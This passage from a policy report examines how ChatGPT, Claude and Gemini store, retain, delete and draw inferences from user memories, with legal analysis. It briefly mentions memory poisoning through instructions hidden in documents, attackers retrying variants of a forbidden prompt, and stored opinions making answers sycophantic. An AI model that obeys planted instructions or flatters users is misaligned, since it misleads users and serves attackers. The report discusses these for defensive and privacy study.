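The percentages in the study therefore describe the older system, which some users can still switch back to. Nobody has published a comparable audit of the new system. Such an audit would be harder because a synthesis of many chats has no single triggering message to check it against. The finding about requests probably holds more strongly now, since OpenAI designed the new process to work without requests.

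### What the companies say they leave out

In 2024, OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* promised to steer ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive details, such as health information, unless the user asked. In January 2026 the company's help page still said that it had trained ChatGPT this way. The study's data don't fit that promise well. About 143 entries (7 per cent) were labelled sensitive, but only 84 entries of any kind followed a detected request. Unless the labels or the keyword search were badly wrong, ChatGPT stored dozens of sensitive facts without being asked.

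By October 2026, the main help page no longer contained the promise and instead warned that sensitive information can appear in memory. But OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*, a help page for a different feature, still repeated the old wording in September. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Policy* also says that, with memory on, conversations that use connected health accounts can create memories. Users would be wise to rely on the warning rather than the old promise.

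Anthropic has the most definite rule of the three companies. Claude doesn't save sensitive topics unless the user opts in, and it never saves a few kinds of information. It shows a notice in the chat the first time it declines to save something sensitive, and users who have opted in see one each time it saves a sensitive item. If they later turn the setting off, Claude removes the sensitive items it had saved.

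Google's rule instead limits what Gemini concludes or says. Venkatachary (2026), in *Building Personal Intelligence*, writes that Gemini tries not to make "proactive assumptions" about matters such as health, although users can still raise them. The rule doesn't stop Google from keeping the chat or email that contains the information. Declining Personal Intelligence doesn't turn off memory of past chats either, according to Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence*.

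OpenAI and Anthropic also publish general documents on how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to "safeguarding individuals’ privacy in their interactions with AI". It also ranks instructions by authority and lets context such as a user's history override only the lowest rank, called guidelines. A remembered preference for blunt answers can therefore change ChatGPT's tone, but no remembered fact should permit something that a higher-ranked rule forbids. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, and its *Model Release Notes* list no changes concerning privacy or memory.

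*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, but favours clear rules where errors are serious enough that people need to be able to predict and check what the model does. Claude's memory is divided in roughly this way. A fixed rule keeps out identity numbers, while Claude uses its judgement to decide whether a changed deadline is worth saving.

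### Three rules for what to write down

A designer could have an assistant store only what the user asks it to remember, anything outside a list of sensitive categories, or only what a foreseeable task needs. Each rule treats the three entries from the pregnancy example differently. The last column of the table uses the invented figures from earlier, where 1% of users are pregnant and each entry multiplies the odds of pregnancy by six.

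| Rule | Has stopped drinking alcohol | Wants recipes without soft cheese or raw fish | Hospital appointment every fourth Tuesday | Probability of pregnancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Stored | Stored | Stored | 69% |
| Only on request | Not stored, since the user mentioned it in passing | Stored if the user asks | Stored if the user asks | 1% to 27% |
| No sensitive categories | Stored | Stored | Not stored | 27% |
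| Only for a foreseeable task | Stored as "suggest alcohol-free drinks" | Stored | Stored as "busy every fourth Tuesday" | About 27% |

The request rule is the easiest to explain, and it would have removed nearly everything Dash and colleagues found. But it depends on people knowing in advance what will matter. In the interviews with disabled users, half of those who discussed a control for marking messages turned it down, one of them for this reason. The rule also doesn't stop the assistant from combining facts it was asked to remember. A user tired of repeating things might ask it to remember all three facts, which would bring the probability back to 69%.

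OpenAI's experience suggests that many users would find such a memory disappointing. The first version of its memory feature depended on strong cues such as "remember", and OpenAI compares using it to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. OpenAI was promoting the replacement when it made this comparison, but the complaint is plausible.

The category rule works well when the harm comes from the item itself. Garimella found two entries containing working credentials, one of them a database username and password that a student had typed in to get help with homework. Nobody needs an assistant to remember those, and a filter can detect a password without any other information about the user.

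The foreseeable-task rule can change an entry as well as keep or drop it. To plan a week away, an assistant needs to know which Tuesdays are taken, but not that the user spends them in a hospital. For a dinner menu, "suggest alcohol-free drinks" is enough and, unlike "has stopped drinking", does not reveal a recent change. The table assumes that the shortened appointment entry gives no evidence of pregnancy and that the reworded drinks entry is as strong a clue as the original. Under these assumptions, the estimated probability of pregnancy is the same under the category rule and the task rule, though the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Only the task rule lets the assistant plan around the appointment.

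Its weakness is the word "foreseeable". ChatGPT already saves what "might be useful for future conversations", and almost anything might be. The rule limits what is stored only if the system must name the task, preferably a kind the user has requested before. If a user often asks for recipes, the assistant has a reason to keep the entry on cheese and fish. It is much harder to name a task that needs the student's password or the fact that a user feels lonely. The rule would also exclude many opinions. Stored opinions made answers sycophantic in the PersistBench tests.

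The rules probably work better together than alone. An assistant can apply the task rule to ordinary entries, use a short list of forbidden items to exclude passwords and identity numbers, and store sensitive facts only on request.

All three rules cover only what the system writes to memory. If the assistant can also search old chats, it can still find the hospital appointment, so a designer would have to apply the same limits to the search.

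### Conclusions that no entry states

A ban on categories applies to each entry by its subject, so it misses the pregnancy, which no single entry mentions. Checking combinations of entries is hard because 200 entries can form over a million groups of three.

Widening the ban doesn't solve this. A filter would have to treat diet as health information to catch the recipe preference, and the assistant would then not store the fact that a user is vegetarian. Shopping habits, sleep and travel can also be clues to health, so a ban that blocked every clue would leave very little for the assistant to remember.

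A filter can even hide the conclusion from the user while keeping the evidence. Suppose the user had said, "I'm pregnant, so no soft cheese or raw fish." A system that saves only the second half has followed its rule, and a user who checks the list sees only a food preference. Anyone who reads that entry alongside the other two can still infer the pregnancy.

People also disagree about what belongs in a category. Dash and colleagues wrote down their definitions and still disagreed on about one judgement in eight. An assistant has to make these judgements during a conversation, usually without anyone checking them.

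### The cost of storing less

Forgetting also has drawbacks, and they are probably greatest for health information. Health was the most common topic in the conversations that Karnam and colleagues collected, at 10.1%. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) reports an example from Wadsworth Kaplan of OpenAI, who was preparing for a trip and had been advised by a nurse to get four vaccinations. ChatGPT recommended a fifth because of laboratory results that Wadsworth Kaplan had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed.

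None of the three rules would clearly have kept those results. They are health data, the story includes no request to remember them, and a system could hardly have predicted the trip. One anecdote from the company that sells the product doesn't show how often this happens, and the traveller could have uploaded the results again. But people can only do that if they realise an old result matters, and in this case the assistant pointed it out.

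The shortened entries have a similar drawback. An assistant that has stored only that the user is busy every fourth Tuesday has less reason to suggest asking a pharmacist before taking a painkiller. It could partly compensate by asking everyone about pregnancy, illness and other medicines before discussing painkillers, as a pharmacist does. The user would have one more question to answer, but the assistant would not need to store a guess.

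For less serious matters, an assistant without memory is mostly just less convenient. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a user asks what to buy for "my underwater photography setup". ChatGPT gives a general checklist without memory, but with memory it names a trigger that fits the user's camera. The user could have typed the camera's name, but many of the disabled users in the interview study were glad to avoid this sort of repetition.

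### Other people in the record

Assistants also store what users say about their families and colleagues. Garimella found identifying information about other people in 703 entries (5.8%), from more than a quarter of the users. These entries covered children's names and ages, spouses' employers and the behaviour of former partners. Claude's default memory includes "the people and places in your work and life".

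People whom users mention did not agree to have their information stored and usually have no way of finding out that it was. European law gives people rights over data that a company holds about them, even if someone else supplied it, but they have to know about the data to use those rights. Storing only what the user asks the assistant to remember does not help, because the user's request is not the other person's consent. Filters for sensitive topics may not help either. Anthropic describes its sensitive topics as things "like your health", which leaves it unclear whether a sister's illness counts.

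Entries about other people can also be combined. Garimella gives the example of a user from Berlin who works as a senior data engineer at SAP and whose wife, Maria, is pregnant with their second child. With all three facts, a stranger could probably find the couple in two LinkedIn searches. The record reveals Maria's pregnancy, though she may never have used ChatGPT.

The same could be true of the three entries about alcohol, food and hospital visits. Perhaps the user gave up drinking to support a pregnant partner, cooks for both of them and goes to the check-ups. The assistant would then be wrong to conclude that the user is pregnant, but its record would still reveal the partner's pregnancy. Venkatachary lists this kind of confusion among Gemini's known problems. In one example, Gemini takes concert tickets bought for a brother as evidence that the user likes heavy metal.

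A ban on storing facts about other people would make an assistant nearly useless for family life, since it could not remember a child's nut allergy. The task rule is more workable. In Anthropic's own example, an assistant that drafts updates for a manager needs to store how the manager likes them written. That task gives it no reason to store that the manager is getting divorced, even if the user mentioned it in the same message.

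Askell and colleagues offer some support for such a limit. They distinguish the people Claude acts for, such as users, from people whose interests it should merely take into account, such as third parties in a conversation. Someone the user only talks about seems to belong in the second group. On that reading, a user can choose to have the assistant remember their own illness, but if they ask it to remember a colleague's illness, it should at least consider what the colleague would want.

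## How long should memories last, and what does deletion remove?

Suppose the user who planned the birthday dinner no longer wants ChatGPT to keep a record that they have stopped drinking, so they delete the chat in which they mentioned it. The chat disappears from their history at once, but the remark may also be in a saved memory, a profile summary, a file, a search index, a log and a backup. Deleting the chat removes only some of these copies.

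### One remark and its copies

OpenAI schedules a deleted chat for permanent removal from its systems within 30 days, according to its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Archiving a chat only hides it. OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT* explains that if a chat drew on an email from a connected account, deleting the chat also removes its copy of the email, but disconnecting the account does not.

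Deleting the chat does not delete a saved memory made from it. If the user deletes only the saved memory, ChatGPT can still draw on the chat. OpenAI therefore tells users to remove the information from every place it appears, including the memory summary, archived chats, saved files and connected apps. If ChatGPT saved the dinner menu as a file with a note about alcohol-free drinks, the user has to delete the file too. OpenAI may then keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days.

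Claude's older memory system left deleted chats out of its next daily summary. Anthropic warns that in the current system, entries made from a chat remain after the user deletes the chat, so the user has to find and delete them in the memory settings. The older system shows that deleting a chat can also remove text derived from it. To do the same with separate entries, a system would have to record which chats each entry came from and check that record whenever a user deletes a chat.

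In Gemini, deleting a chat stops the assistant from using it for personalisation, but instructions the user asked it to save remain. Google says that after a user deletes an email from Gmail, Gemini's answers may take days to change. Spark, a Gemini feature that carries out longer tasks, keeps working files on a remote computer, and these can include sensitive details from connected apps. Deleting Gemini activity does not remove these files, which have a separate delete button.

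Lawyers disagree somewhat about the search index, which holds passages as lists of numbers. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, argues that storing chats this way can put personal information deep in a system, where it is hard to delete. Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, argue that saved memory usually sits in storage that a company can search and identify, much like an ordinary database. Both points seem right about different things. A company can delete one list of numbers if it knows which chat the list came from, but it is much harder to remove one remark from a summary that has blended it with twenty others.

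### Retention periods at the end of 2026

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| A saved chat that the user never deletes | Kept until the user deletes it | Kept as long as "reasonably necessary" | Deleted after 18 months by default |
| A chat that the user deletes | Removed within 30 days | Removed within 30 days | Removed in about two months, or up to six in backups |
| Memory made from that chat | Saved memories remain | Memory entries remain | No longer used to personalise answers, but saved instructions remain |
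| Main exceptions | De-identified chats, security, legal duties | De-identified training data for up to five years, flagged chats for up to two | Chats seen by human reviewers, for up to three years |

These periods apply to personal accounts. Gemini users can change the 18-month period to three or 36 months, or turn off automatic deletion. Google says its two-month period often includes up to a month in which it can recover data removed by mistake. If the user had made the remark about alcohol to Gemini and deleted the chat on 1 December 2026, the chat would probably be gone from the main systems around the start of February and from the last backups by June.

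The exceptions allow much longer retention than the ordinary periods. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* allows the company to keep chats in its training systems for up to five years, without identifying details, if the user has agreed to training. Deleting a chat excludes it from future model training but doesn't remove its effect on models already trained on it. If automated systems flag a chat for breaking the rules, Anthropic may keep the text for two years and its safety scores for seven. If a user gives an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company may keep the related data for five years.

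Google separates chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, so deleting the account's activity doesn't delete the reviewed copies. The separation protects the privacy of someone asking for a recipe quite well, but it does much less for someone whose chat mentions a job, a city and a spouse's name. Lermen and colleagues showed how well language models can match such details to people.

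### What the law requires

Under the GDPR's principle of storage limitation, a company may keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as its purpose for using them requires. The regulation sets no fixed period. People can also demand erasure, for example when the company no longer needs the data or when they withdraw the consent it relied on. The company normally has a month to respond. It may refuse if it needs the data for a legal claim, or if European or national law requires the company to keep them.

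Storage limitation works best when a purpose has an obvious end. A courier, for example, needs an address only until the parcel arrives. But almost any fact about a user could help with some future request, so a company can argue that personalisation requires keeping everything for as long as the account exists. The rule of storing only what a foreseeable task needs would make this argument harder to sustain. If the system had recorded "suggest alcohol-free drinks" for a birthday dinner, the purpose of that record would end once the dinner was over.

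A company can also hold different copies on different legal grounds. In Europe, Google relies on consent for Memory, on its contract with the user for answering questions, and on its own "legitimate interests" for improving its services. A user who withdraws consent to Memory should have a strong claim to have the memory summary erased, but Google may still have grounds to keep the chats it was based on.

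Old entries can also be unlawful because, as Loomba and Leong point out, the GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate and up to date. In their example, a user with a gluten allergy asks an assistant to recommend a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, and the assistant wrongly concludes that the user no longer has the allergy. The entry about alcohol would raise the same problem if the user had started drinking again.

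EU lawmakers had not changed these rules by late October 2026, though they were negotiating. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes as a package to cut the cost of complying with the GDPR and other digital laws. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed their position. They still had to reach a deal with the European Parliament, where divisions in the largest party group had caused talks to pause, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an article by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv.

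The change most relevant to retention concerns the definition of personal data. The Commission wanted to make clear that information need not be personal data for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying the person. That could have exempted some de-identified chats from storage limitation. White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states would keep the existing definition. They would add wording on pseudonymisation, which The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) explains as a technique that makes data harder to link to a person.

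The United States has no general federal law on how long companies may keep consumer data. California's privacy act, the CCPA, requires larger businesses to tell people how long they will keep each category of information, or how they will decide. It also forbids them to keep the information longer than is reasonably necessary for the purpose they disclosed. Californians can ask a business to delete information it collected from them, but this right may not cover conclusions the business drew itself. Virginia's deletion right is broader and includes data that a company obtained about a person. California's regulations let a business leave deleted data in a backup until it next uses that backup.

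Chatbot bills have so far done little to address retention. The People-First Chatbot Bill, a model text from the Consumer Federation of America, raises questions about users' access to their chat logs, the sale of those logs and the use of inferences in advertising. In Congress, the GUARD Act would ban companion chatbots for minors, and the SAFE Bots Act also aims to protect young users. Zweifel-Keegan found dozens of state bills on chatbot safety, few of which dealt with privacy, and warned that a law covering only "inputs" and "outputs" could miss the hidden steps in between, where a system looks up stored details about the user and may log what it finds.

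### The New York Times and the deleted chats

Every company's deletion promise has an exception for legal duties, and in 2025 that exception applied to most ChatGPT users. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers had brought similar claims. The publishers wanted evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and they suspected that people who used it to get around a paywall were especially likely to delete their chats.

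On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output it would otherwise have deleted, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. Lightcap (2025) explained in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* that the order covered free and paid personal accounts, the Team plan and most developers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface. It did not cover Enterprise or Edu customers, or developers whose contracts meant that OpenAI stored nothing. OpenAI put the preserved chats in a separate store that only a small legal and security team could open.

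Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer at the time, called the demand an overreach based on speculation. He was speaking for one party to the lawsuit, but the conflict with European law was real. The GDPR's exception for legal duties covers only EU and member state law, so an American order did not qualify. OpenAI would probably have had to rely on the exception for legal claims.

OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. The company still holds some data from April to September of that year, though none from conversations originating in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The period probably starts in April because chats that users deleted that month were still within the 30-day deletion period when the order arrived. A user who deleted a medical question that May could not get OpenAI to erase it on time.

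The publishers also wanted to read chats. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million, far fewer than they had asked for, but later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant chats. In November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and a district judge upheld her order in January 2026. The judges considered users adequately protected because OpenAI would first remove identifying details and the publishers' lawyers had to keep the chats confidential. mguhlin reports in *What Happens to Deleted AI Chats?* that the sample is random and covers December 2022 to November 2024.

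Those dates suggest that the sample consists mostly of chats that users had kept, since OpenAI would normally have erased deleted ones long before. If ChatGPT had deleted all chats after 18 months, as Gemini does by default, the chats from the first 17 of those 24 months would have been gone by the time of the November order. The lawsuit might already have obliged OpenAI to keep some of them, though, so a retention limit protects people best if it takes effect before anyone sues.

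### Reasons to forget and reasons to keep

Viktor Mayer-Schönberger made the best-known argument for forgetting in his book *Delete* (2009). For most of history, people forgot nearly everything, because remembering took effort and recording cost money. Now storage is cheap, and deleting information takes more effort than keeping it. He thought that perfect records make it hard for people to change, because others keep judging them by what they once did or said. He proposed that software require people to set an expiry date for each piece of information they save, and delete the information on that date. People could choose a distant date, but they would have to think about how long to keep the information.

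This argument applies to assistants even if nobody else ever sees the record. In the PersistBench tests, stored opinions slanted the answers to neutral questions, so a user who once called pensions a waste of money might get worse advice for years. An expiry date would at least limit how long that lasts. Loomba and Leong add a security reason for expiry. An attacker who plants a false entry in the store, for instance through an instruction hidden in a document, can influence later answers until someone removes it.

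A smaller archive also leaves less to seize. In Chatrie, Justice Kagan worried about officials looking back through years of movements with hindsight. Once a chat has been fully erased, no warrant or subpoena can reach it, and neither can a burglar, a hacker or an employer in a lawsuit. Deletion depends less on what a judge later decides than any other protection in this area.

The simplest argument for keeping records is that people find them useful, sometimes in ways they did not foresee, as with the laboratory results behind ChatGPT's vaccination advice. Someone with a long illness may want years of symptoms in one place, and many people would regret losing conversations about a parent's death or a child's first year. When Anthropic moved users to Claude's new memory, it let them export the old one until September 2026 in case something had gone missing. Letting people export their records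 partly answers the argument for keeping them, since people can keep their own history without the company keeping it too.

Accountability is harder to reconcile with deletion. If an assistant gives dangerous advice about a painkiller, the user or a regulator may need to show what it had in memory that day. Companies also use stored chats to catch misuse. Since June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days of retention for business customers who use its most capable models and previously had none. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work, and each may look harmless by itself.

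That is the reasoning of the mosaic cases, applied to a company that aggregates records to protect other people from some of its customers. It is a good reason to keep records for a while, but not to keep an open-ended memory. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained chats, reviewers leave a log they cannot alter, and the company deletes unflagged material after 30 days. The assistant does not have to keep using the records for any of this. A company could keep a short-term, locked record for safety and a separate memory for the user, each with its own limits.

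### Four ways to forget

A system can forget records automatically, based on their age or use. It can also let the user decide what to forget, or gradually make its records vaguer. The pregnancy example, with the same invented odds, allows a rough comparison of these methods. Suppose the entry about alcohol dates from 1 January, the one about food from 1 March and the one about the hospital from 1 May.

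With a fixed expiry of 18 months, the store would hold all three entries from May until July of the following year, long after any birth. The estimated probability of pregnancy would stay at 69%. With a three-month limit, the alcohol entry would expire on 1 April, a month before the hospital entry arrived. The store would never hold more than two of the three, and the estimate would not go above 27%. A short limit therefore restricts inference only when the entries arrive further apart than the limit. If the user mentioned all three in the same week, the limit would have no effect for three months. It would also delete a record of a nut allergy after three months, unless the user could exempt it.

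Letting memories fade when they go unused follows their usefulness more closely. MemoryBank, one of the systems in the MemJoin tests, borrows a formula from research on human forgetting. An entry's retention is e^(−t/S), where t is the time since the system last recalled it and S is its strength, which starts at one and rises by one with each recall. If t is in days, an entry never recalled falls to about 0.1% after a week, while one recalled nine times is still at about 50% a week after its last recall.

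Decay would quickly remove a password that a student typed once. But a user who asks for recipes every week keeps renewing the soft cheese entry, and one who often plans trips keeps renewing the hospital appointment. Decay would probably leave all three entries because all three are useful. MemJoin cannot measure how well decay limits inference over months, since each history had only four or five sessions. Al-Tawaha and colleagues offer some indirect support for decay, because the design that favoured recent exchanges caused fewer violations than designs that searched widely through old material.

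An assistant can also stop using a fact without deleting it. OpenAI says that the details ChatGPT takes from past chats can change as it updates what is helpful to remember, while saved memories last until the user deletes them. The original chats stay in the account either way, so a court could still obtain a fact that no longer appears in answers.

Reviewing stored memories helps users catch mistakes and entries that are embarrassing on their own. Claude lists its entries by topic, and ChatGPT can show sources below an answer, though OpenAI warns that these may not include every factor. Review does little to limit what can be inferred from entries in combination, because a user who sees a recipe preference on a list has no reason to connect it with a Tuesday appointment. Few people are likely to go through hundreds of entries regularly.

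Reducing detail limits inference most directly, because it weakens each clue while keeping some of its usefulness. Google already does this with some other records. It removes part of the internet address from advertising logs after nine months and cookie information after 18 months. Before storing a location with a Gemini chat, Google widens it to an area of more than three square kilometres with at least 1,000 users. In an assistant's memory, the hospital appointment might become "busy every fourth Tuesday" and the food entry "prefers cooked food". If each vaguer entry multiplied the odds by two instead of six, the three together would give a probability of only about 7%.

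The timing still matters, since blurring a record of a pregnancy after 18 months is too late to protect anyone. A rule can also blur the wrong detail. Google's threshold of 1,000 users makes it hard to identify a stranger from an area, but Gemini stores the area with the user's account, so a wide area near a specialist hospital, recorded every fourth Tuesday, could still suggest regular treatment.

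All four methods fail if the system drew the conclusion before it removed the evidence. An entry with "may be pregnant" written on 2 May would start its own three-month period, and each revision of a summary could restart that summary's period. To prevent this, a derived entry would have to take the earliest expiry date among its source entries, which again requires the system to track each entry's sources.

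### Moving the record to the phone

A company can also change where it keeps a record. Google announced in December 2023 that it would move Location History, by then called Timeline, from its servers to users' phones, and it completed the change in 2025. It also cut the default retention period for new users from 18 months to three. Users can still back up their Timeline to Google's servers in an encrypted form that Google says it cannot read.

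The change affected police searches more than most court rulings have, because police could no longer use geofence warrants to get this data. They can still get a warrant for one suspect's phone. If assistants kept memory on the phone, investigators could similarly no longer ask a company for every account that mentions abortion pills.

The move had drawbacks for users, who could no longer view their Timeline in a web browser. In March 2025 Google confirmed that a technical fault had deleted some people's records, and users without an encrypted backup could not recover them. Anyone who can unlock a phone can also see the records stored on it, and for many people that includes a partner.

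An assistant's memory would be harder to move to the phone than a list of places. The largest models run in data centres, so the phone would have to send the relevant entries to the company with each request, and the company might log them for 30 days or more. Current products are built around the company's servers. Anthropic's Cowork, for example, cannot use Claude's memory when it runs on the user's own computer. Even so, if the store moved, the company would receive a few entries at a time instead of holding all of them. But when the user asked for help planning a week away, the phone could send all three pregnancy entries at once, and the model could combine them as it does now.

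## What control can people have over conclusions drawn from their history?

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let users read, correct and delete what the assistant has stored. But an assistant can draw a conclusion without storing it. When the user from the pregnancy example asks for help planning a week away, the model can treat them as probably pregnant while it writes the answer, and the system may keep no record of that inference. The user would then not find it in the settings, and the model could draw the same conclusion the next time the system retrieves the three entries together.

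### Deleting one entry out of three

With the invented odds used earlier, the entries about alcohol, food and the hospital give a 69% probability of pregnancy. If the user deletes the hospital appointment, the probability falls to 27%, and if they also delete the recipe preference, it falls to 6%. It returns to the starting 1% only when all three are deleted, and by then the assistant can't plan a menu or work around the Tuesdays. The user would also have to know which entries to delete.

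Suppose instead that the system has written "may be pregnant" into a profile summary. Deleting that line leaves the evidence for it in place, including the original chats, so the next revision could produce it again. OpenAI warns that if a user turns ChatGPT's memory off and later back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from chats still in the history.

Correcting the record works better than deleting from it, but only when the assistant's guess is wrong. A user who takes immune-suppressing drugs can tell the assistant that they are not pregnant, and that statement outweighs all three clues. Correction doesn't help a pregnant user who wants to keep the pregnancy private, because the guess is already right.

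Users can't always see the whole record either. ChatGPT's memory summary may omit some of it, a limitation mentioned in the headline of Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*. Anthropic says everything Claude remembers appears in its list of topics, which is better. But even a complete list doesn't show users what conclusions can be drawn from it.

### What users think the assistant keeps

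For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, mainly about ChatGPT. Some thought its memory lasted for only one chat, while others thought their chats became part of the model's training data. A third group thought it picked out important points and stored them separately, which is close to how saved memories work. The rest said they didn't know, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature.

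The first of these beliefs is probably the most dangerous when it comes to inference, because people who think a new chat starts from nothing have no reason to consider what today's question about cheese could reveal when combined with something they said in March.

Few people in these studies describe checking what assistants remember about them. One of Zhang and colleagues' participants had switched memory on and never opened the page for managing it. Among the disabled users whom Taheri and colleagues interviewed, one had never looked at their saved memories, and another learned during the interview that assistants save them. A third regularly asked each assistant what information it had about them, found the answers about 90% right and corrected the rest. Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 users for *AI Never Forgets*, and most were unpleasantly surprised by what ChatGPT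 remembered about them.

Interviews with a few dozen people can't establish how many users open the settings, and Zhang and colleagues' participants were mostly students in their twenties. But they were better educated than the general public, so other users probably make similar mistakes.

Several of them had thought about inference. One was certain that ChatGPT could tell his profession from his questions, and another compared being subject to such inferences to "running naked". They wanted the assistant to list what it had inferred, show how confident it was and let them delete it. Taheri and colleagues describe an inferred trait as "a disclosure the sender never made", and two of their participants had noticed an assistant inferring their disability. One, who is blind and uses ChatGPT to process transcripts about blindness, wasn't sure they had ever told it directly and thought it had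 picked this up from the content.

### When a conclusion counts as personal data

In *Opinion No. 20-303* (2022), California Attorney General Rob Bonta told a state legislator that the CCPA, the state's privacy act, generally lets people demand to see conclusions that a business has itself drawn about them.

Bonta set two conditions for when a business must disclose an inference. The business must have drawn it from the kinds of information the act lists, which include purchases, online activity, public records and other inferences. It must also use the inference to build a profile, that is, to predict something about the person. A shop that works out a customer's full postcode to deliver a parcel, and then deletes it, has not built a profile. Some businesses had argued that their inferences were trade secrets. Bonta replied that the algorithm might be one, but the act requires a business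 to disclose only what the algorithm produced about one person. A business that refuses must explain why, and ultimately prove that the inference itself is a trade secret. He also gave pregnancy as an example of a label that can be especially painful when it is wrong or out of date.

If a company stored "may be pregnant" in a profile summary, the entry would seem to meet both conditions. The case is harder if the model made the guess during one answer and the guess was not kept, because Bonta wrote about inferences that a business "holds", and the company would have nothing to hand over. His opinion does not bind the courts, though they usually give such opinions some weight.

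Californians have a right to know what personal information a business has collected *about* them, but their right to deletion covers only what it collected *from* them. They might therefore be able to see an inference about them without being able to have it erased. Since 2023 they can also have inaccurate information corrected, but this helps only if the inference is wrong.

European law gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, such as health and sexual orientation, and companies often need explicit consent to use them. The leading case on inferences is *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20), which the EU's Court of Justice decided in August 2022. Lithuania required people in public service to declare their private interests, and its ethics commission published the declarations online. The declarations included details of a spouse, cohabitee or partner,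 according to law.co.il's *EU Court Takes a Broad View* (2022). A partner's name isn't sensitive by itself, but it lets a reader infer someone's sexual orientation. The Court held that this was enough for the extra protection to apply. According to the law firm Wiggin, it reasoned that protecting only data that reveal a trait directly would not fit the GDPR as a whole.

In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court went further and said that the stricter rules apply whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to find it out. In Lindenapotheke (2024), it held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data, even if the medicines need no prescription and the customer might be buying them for someone else. A probable conclusion can therefore be enough, which suggests that the three entries together might count as health data even if the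 user is not pregnant.

The limit of this reasoning is much less clear. If every clue to someone's health is health data, an assistant might need explicit consent to process a request for recipes without soft cheese, which can suggest pregnancy. In *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), the law professor Daniel Solove argues that the law should regulate harm and risk instead of sensitive categories, because sensitive inferences are so easy to draw from ordinary data. A draft of the European Commission's Digital Omnibus, leaked in November 2025, would instead have limited the strict rules to data that reveal a trait directly, but the Commission dropped that change before publishing its proposal.

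### Decisions and guidance since 2025

A mobile phone operator refused someone a contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that the person was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that giving them a mathematical formula was not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. The ruling covers automated decisions with significant effects, so it would probably help someone who lost a loan because of a guess about pregnancy, but not someone who got a more cautious packing list because of the same guess.

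In January 2026, the UK's data protection regulator listed the unintended inference of special category data among the risks of AI agents.

Some American states have privacy laws that cover inferences. Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, covers health information that a company derives from other data. The state attorney general's guidance gives the example of a retailer's "pregnancy prediction score". Connecticut amended its privacy act so that, from July 2026, people can ask to see inferences drawn about them as well as the underlying data. In July 2025 the health website Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million to settle a California enforcement case that partly concerned article titles it had shared with advertisers. Some of the titles suggested that the reader had just received a diagnosis.

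These rules give people better access to conclusions that a company has stored or acted on. None of them clearly covers a conclusion that a model forms for a single answer and the system then discards.

### A right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who study technology law and ethics at Oxford, argued in 2019 that European law controls the data going into a system much better than the conclusions drawn from it. The case law at the time partly supported them. The Court of Justice held in 2014 that an official's legal analysis of a residence application was not personal data, but in 2017 it held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were.

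They proposed a "right to reasonable inferences" for high-risk cases, in which a conclusion invades someone's privacy or damages their reputation, is hard to verify and feeds into an important decision. Before drawing such conclusions, a company would have to justify three things:

- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose
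- whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable

The person could then challenge a conclusion they considered unreasonable.

In the pregnancy example, the first two requirements matter most. Under them, an employer or advertiser might have to stop using even a true guess if recipe requests were not an acceptable basis for it, whereas a right to correction can remove only a false one. No other legal right discussed here offers this protection as directly.

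Critics doubt that a new right is needed or that it would reach far enough. Dara Hallinan and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2020 that the GDPR's accuracy principle already applies to opinions about people. If so, people can contest badly founded inferences now, and the third requirement adds less than it seems to. Alicia Solow-Niederman made a more fundamental criticism in 2022, arguing that laws built around individuals controlling their own data cannot adequately address machine learning, which uses data about some people to draw conclusions about others. The model interprets the three entries using patterns learned from other people's writing, and the user has no rights over that writing.

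A lender can document one scoring method before using it, but an assistant built on a general-purpose model may draw millions of different conclusions a day that nobody chose in advance. A company could more plausibly justify kinds of use than each conclusion. For example, it might let a guess that someone is pregnant affect advice on medicines but not advertising.

Minnesota has enacted something like the second half of the proposal. Since July 2025, people there have been able to question the result of profiling that affects important matters such as loans or housing, and to see the data used. They can have the decision reconsidered if the data were wrong, but the law gives them less recourse if the data were right and the conclusion was merely intrusive.

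### Showing which memories shaped an answer

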